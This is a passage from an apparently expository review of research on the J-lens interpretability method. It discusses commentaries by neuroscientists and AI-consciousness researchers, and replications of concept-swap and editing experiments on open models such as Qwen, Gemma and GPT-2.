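The other looped model, Ouro-2.6B, can restore a concept after an edit because it rebuilds the content of its J-lens directions in each of its four loops. Wang and Reid therefore had to maintain their edits through all the remaining loops. One of their ablations also had no effect when they removed one direction but did when they removed ten. In either case, researchers who edited too little of the model could mistake the result for evidence of a parallel route.

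### What the commentaries add

Anthropic invited three commentaries on the J-lens paper and published them together as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). All three are favourable, but they support different claims.

The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache describe swapping a concept and watching the model's reasoning change as "an experiment that remains a dream for neuroscientists". They are especially impressed by how selective the Spanish-to-French swap was. But they are interested in how closely this resembles conscious access in humans, so their endorsement is little evidence on whether a country vector contains a capital. They also discussed the work with Anthropic several times, and some of their suggestions led to new experiments.

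Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study the possibility of consciousness in AI systems, accept that the paper provides strong evidence for a privileged set of representations, but they are less convinced that these form a unified system. They point out that the J-lens should find vectors with large effects, and that each vector could have its effect through a different mechanism. They also expect the J-lens directions to match the model's real concepts only approximately, since the directions are tied to tokens. Neither doubt invalidates a country swap. The model could use France in one way to find a capital and in another to find a language, and the country would still mediate both answers.

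Nanda, who examines the rival explanations most closely, finds the evidence for intermediate concepts compelling overall, partly because it includes poetry, arithmetic and the A/B choices as well as factual questions. But he expects errors in the J-lens vectors to matter more for editing than for reading. Removing an imprecise vector leaves some of the concept behind, and making the edit stronger to compensate also amplifies the error.

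### Replications on open models

Nanda and two colleagues fitted their J-lens for Qwen3.6-27B on 25 passages. They reproduced the multilingual reading and editing results, and found a weak positive effect when they swapped the item a model was about to name. The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, which Nanda thinks could be due to mistakes in the replication or to the model being less capable. Together with the two-hop result described above, these findings partially replicate the original work but leave the most important question for the capital test open.

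Qwen3.6-27B may also be unusually hard to edit this way. In the five-model comparison by Gong and colleagues, it had by far the lowest rate of clean swaps. The higher rates in the other four models are good evidence that two-hop swaps aren't specific to Claude, but they don't show whether the vectors contain the answers.

*JLence* reports a control on smaller models that applied its France-to-China swap to a question about Germany. In Qwen2.5-7B, Beijing's probability stayed at about 0.5%, as it should, but in the 1.5-billion-parameter version, Berlin's probability fell from 48% to under 1%. The chat version of Gemma-2-9B gave "Berlin" a probability of 58% before the swap and "Beijing" a probability of 72% after it.

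The vectors for European countries probably overlap, so a state about Germany contains some "France", which the swap exchanges for China. In Gemma, the edit seems to work roughly as "replace this European country with China". A successful swap on the Lyon prompt would still show that the model can look up a capital from the China vector, unless that vector contains "Beijing". But it would be poor evidence that the model had represented France in particular. Running the same swap on cities in neighbouring countries is an easy way to detect this problem.

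The selective effect of the Spanish-to-French swap did not replicate either. *JLence* tested models with up to 9 billion parameters, and the swap changed their answers about the language but also made them continue the passage in French. Its author suspects that the swap is selective only in much larger models, although differences in method could also explain the result.

*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* found that the J-lens was worse than the logit lens at recovering the model's next token at all 11 layers, on 60 prompts. This is weak evidence about whether a country swap would work in GPT-2, because the J-lens was also the worst of three lenses at recovering the next token in Sonnet 4.5, where its directions worked best for swaps.
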